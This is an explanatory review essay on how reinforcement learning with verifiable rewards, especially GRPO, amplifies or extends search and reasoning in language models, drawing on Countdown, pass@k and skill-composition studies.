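Written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets a transformer compute more successive steps than its layers allow in one pass, and the text serves as its memory. To write a 5,000-token response, the model makes 5,000 passes through the same weights, and each pass can use the earlier results and failed attempts in the text.

Many experiments use Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a model might write that 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, work out that neither adding nor subtracting the remaining 25 gives 32, and start over. It could then try 30 − 25 = 5, add 3 to get 8, and multiply by 4 to get 32. This is an inner search, because the model has proposed options, worked out their consequences and compared these with a goal, all with its parameters fixed. The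 immediate goal is easy to find because the prompt states it, although the model may also be aiming at something else, such as a good grade.

Text prediction alone can produce a search like this. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, generated 500,000 four-number Countdown puzzles, each with 1,152 possible search paths. A depth-first search program solved 57% of them. The researchers trained a 17-million-parameter transformer to predict the program's complete search records, including dead ends, and it learned to search the same way. They trained a second transformer on only the correct solutions, so at test time it made many separate attempts instead of backtracking.

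With equal computation, the second model did better on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. On Countdown, the backtracking model copied the program's inefficiencies and tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program did. The model did better when Qin and colleagues left one step out of each training record. Part of the search can evidently take place inside the network, which fits the evidence that networks can look a short way ahead within a single pass.

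### How GRPO turns a check into an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the model's final answer against a known solution or runs its code on tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. According to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), most of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of G answers to the same problem and gives answer i the advantage

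Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

where r is the reward, std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient, and the group's mean serves as the baseline.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If three answers were correct, each would get only 0.58, so GRPO gives rare successes more weight. If all four answers scored the same, every advantage would be 0.

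The model therefore learns from a group of four attempts only if the group contains both a success and a failure. When the model solves a problem half the time, 87.5% of groups contain both. At a success rate of 1%, about 4% of groups do, and at 0.01%, about one in 2,500.

All the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If a correct answer includes a dead end and a correction, the update reinforces both, regardless of which step led to success. But if answers that include checking succeed more often, checking will become more common over many problems. The reward can therefore reinforce search without anyone describing a search to the model.

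Qin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained their two Countdown models further with GRPO. The backtracking model had already learned to search from text prediction, and GRPO improved its results at every computation budget. It also found search strategies that were not in its training records. The other model got better at solving a puzzle on its first attempt but gained less from making many attempts.

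### A few bits per problem

A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that with k samples, the model therefore learns at most k bits per prompt about how to do the task. The answers contain far more than k bits, but they come from the model, and without the rewards they don't show what to improve. The rewards carry the full k bits only when the model succeeds 50% of the time. At a 25% success rate, each reward carries 0.81 bits on average, so four samples give about 3.2 bits. At 1%, four samples give only about 0.3 bits.

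One of the training runs by Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times, with four samples per problem each time, so its rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The depth-first search program in the 2019 example takes about 4,000 bits, so the reward could in principle supply a search procedure. However, each bit only marks one of the model's own answers as right or wrong, so the model would first have to produce the procedure by chance.

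Measurements of the parameters also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a limited change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven reinforcement learning algorithms. Only about 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed by more than 0.00001. The figure was 14% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from text prediction to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning changed at least 85% of the parameters.

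The changed parameters were spread across almost all of the weight matrices. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all the other parameters frozen, they got nearly the same model. They think so few parameters changed mainly because the model trains on answers close to those it already gives. But 5% of a model with 70 billion parameters is 3.5 billion parameters, which could easily encode a new algorithm.

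Morris and colleagues set a much tighter limit. They changed each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest components of W itself, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which different layers can share. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions, after GRPO on mathematics problems. The average covers the four tests shown and two others.

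| Test | No training | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| AMC23 (competition problems) | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| AIME24 (harder competition problems) | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Average of six tests | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

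Training just 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from training all of them. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, training 13 parameters with GRPO gave a score of 91%, while training the same number to reproduce given solutions gave 83%. The starting score was 76% in that comparison but 88.2% in the table, so it is unclear how much the model gained on GSM8K. The model improved much more on the harder tests.

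At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 208 bits, which is far too few to encode a search procedure. Nearly all of the improved model's behavior must therefore come from machinery it already had. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. This may be less true of models other than Qwen. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to reach the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

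### Whether the pretrained model could already do it

If reinforcement learning mainly amplifies existing abilities, the pretrained model should be able to solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k samples. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per sample, the chance is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

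Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 samples per problem, the pretrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with few samples, but their starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 samples per problem. Lucky guesses seem to explain little of this, because Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems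 it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the pretrained model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Its success rate on these problems was 23.5% per sample, so it could already solve them fairly often. We can infer little from this about problems that a pretrained model solves once in a million attempts.

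Du and colleagues also tracked which internal features changed during training in a related model. Most of the features that grew concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Adding these features to the untrained model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, changed much less. Some of the gain from short training therefore came from putting answers in a format the grader could read.

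Another way to test amplification is to sharpen the pretrained model's output distribution without training it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. Sampling from this distribution directly takes too much computation, so the method approximates it. It picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based partly on its probability under the pretrained model. On MATH500, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for GRPO. On HumanEval, a programming test, the method scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, though the GRPO model had been trained on mathematics.

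The method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It is a search written by programmers that uses the pretrained model's probabilities as its score. The results therefore show that the pretrained model tends to rank good answers highly, but not that it would find them by searching on its own.

Sharpening works less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) tried the same method on 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The method brought no consistent gain, and more of the answers ended in repetition or never reached a conclusion. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems.

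The researchers then had the pretrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token whenever it differed from the pretrained model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% alone. The later replacements contributed more, and the researchers could not reproduce their effect with fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait".

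The pretrained model can evidently carry out most of the steps of a good solution, but it often doesn't choose the right step at the right time. Whether learning to make these choices counts as a new ability depends on the definition of "ability". Learning to make them matters a great deal for inner search, because a search's effectiveness depends largely on choosing when to check a result or abandon an approach.

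### Why one model learned to search and another stalled

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two pretrained models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen-2.5-3B began to write longer answers and solve more puzzles, and by step 250 its accuracy was about 60%. Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%.

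The researchers looked for four habits in the models' writing: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and as it improved, it checked and backtracked more. At first, it wrote out its checks, for instance that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it tried one solution after another until one worked, usually without writing anything about the failures.

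To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, displayed them. After this "priming", reinforcement learning brought Llama to Qwen's level or above. Priming with solutions that backtracked but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless tokens of the same length, did not help. Llama had therefore lacked the habits, rather than room to write or examples of correct answers.

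The habits can also come from ordinary text prediction. Llama caught up with Qwen after the researchers further pretrained it on mathematical web pages selected and processed to emphasize the four habits. In a model primed with all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

This is fairly direct evidence, at least for small models and one game, that a model that searches in text learns the individual steps from its training text, and that reinforcement learning then makes it use the steps that lead to reward. Without the earlier training on text, reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce.

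Gandhi and colleagues' results also show a weakness of pass@k. Suppose a pretrained model finds the answer to a puzzle in 5% of its attempts and stops after one attempt. If training teaches it to make 20 attempts within one answer and recognize a correct one, its pass@1 rises to 64%. The original model's pass@20 is also 64%, so a comparison at large k would suggest that training had added nothing. But the trained model generates and tests the candidates itself, which is the change that matters for inner search.

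### Problems the pretrained model could not solve

In some experiments, the gains from reinforcement learning last even when the original model gets many attempts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained their own 100-million-parameter models so that they would know exactly what each had seen. Pretraining covered arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if both its steps and its result were right.

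Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, which the pretrained model could already solve given enough attempts. It raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The pretrained model could still occasionally solve problems in this range, which the paper calls its "edge of competence". The gains disappeared when the problems were too far beyond what pretraining had covered.

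The researchers also varied the share of pretraining data that used a particular kind of story, such as animals in a zoo. Reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to that kind of story when the share was 0.1% or less, but it could at 1%. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of tasks, since Yue and colleagues found no new abilities in mathematics and code, and pretrained models have already seen a lot of both.

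Less familiar tasks can give a different result. *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications of what programs do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% before this training. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier model missed, and missed one that the earlier model solved. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts increased, but the earlier model still scored lower with 256 attempts than the trained model did with 8.

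Longer training can also improve reasoning. When Du and colleagues continued one of their runs for another 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Most of the formatting changes happened in the first 50 steps, but reasoning improved slowly, so a study that stops early could miss the improvement.

Reinforcement learning might also combine skills the model already has. In *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026), Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Starting with 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Three small models learned to perform each operation by itself almost perfectly. Qu then used GRPO to train them on sequences of two to four operations, either directly or after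 supervised training on 100 examples of such sequences. The table gives their success on new sequences.

| Model | Examples of sequences | Pass@1 before and after GRPO | Pass@64 before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
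| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations, but this was not enough because they never produced a complete solution that GRPO could reward. Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for GRPO to start from. After a hundred examples, all three models sometimes succeeded, and GRPO then raised their pass@64 as well as their pass@1.

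Other studies also found that models can learn to combine skills but don't do so automatically. Qu cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models that knew two functions to apply one to the result of the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had first seen examples of chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests training on combined tasks directly, because this also improves the separate skills.

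Countdown is an example closer to search. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) described each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and build trees of shapes they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deep ones in which each operation needs the result of the previous one. The models were reusing parts of earlier solutions and had not just memorized which whole solutions worked.

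### The dispute in late 2026

The 2026 papers have moved the argument toward the conditions under which each side is right. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies that it uses for all problems. If w_j(0) is the initial probability of strategy j and f_j is its average success rate, training changes its probability to

w_j(τ) ∝ w_j(0) · exp(τf_j)

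where τ is the amount of training. Suppose strategy A solves three problems out of four and B solves only the fourth, and the model starts by using each half the time. By τ = 4, it uses A 88% of the time. Its average pass@1 has risen from 50% to 69%, but its success on the fourth problem has fallen from 50% to 12%. With three or more attempts per problem, the original model now does better.

Liu proves that whenever each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, any increase in pass@1 lowers success on at least one problem. The proof assumes that training cannot create strategies, so it does not settle whether real training does. The theorem also does not apply when one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, because shifting toward that strategy does not lower success on any problem. Trying strategy A, checking the answer and then trying B if necessary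 would be such a strategy, provided that the model checks reliably and has room for both attempts. Rewarding a pretrained model that occasionally does this could therefore raise its pass@1 without narrowing what it can solve.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, give a different explanation for the mixed results. They first trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits from data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then trained it further with a reward for correct answers. Further training on the common digits narrowed the range of images the network could classify correctly within k attempts. Training on the rare digits widened that range at first, but after longer training the network began to forget the common ones.

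In language models, Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually stays in what theorists call the lazy regime. The parameters θ remain so close to their starting values θ₀ that a straight-line approximation describes the network's output well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The internal features hardly change in this regime, so training mainly adjusts how the network uses them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, hard problems move a model further from its starting point and help most in extending what it can solve. In a subject the model already knows well, forgetting how to solve some easy problems can hide this gain.

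Most of the models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the runs were short. These models seem to have learned most of the steps of a search from text prediction, and to have learned from the reward to use those steps more often and at better moments. A network that stays in the lazy regime is unlikely to have built a new search mechanism inside a single forward pass. Longer training on harder problems is more likely to move a network out of that regime, so these findings are a weaker guide to the largest training runs.
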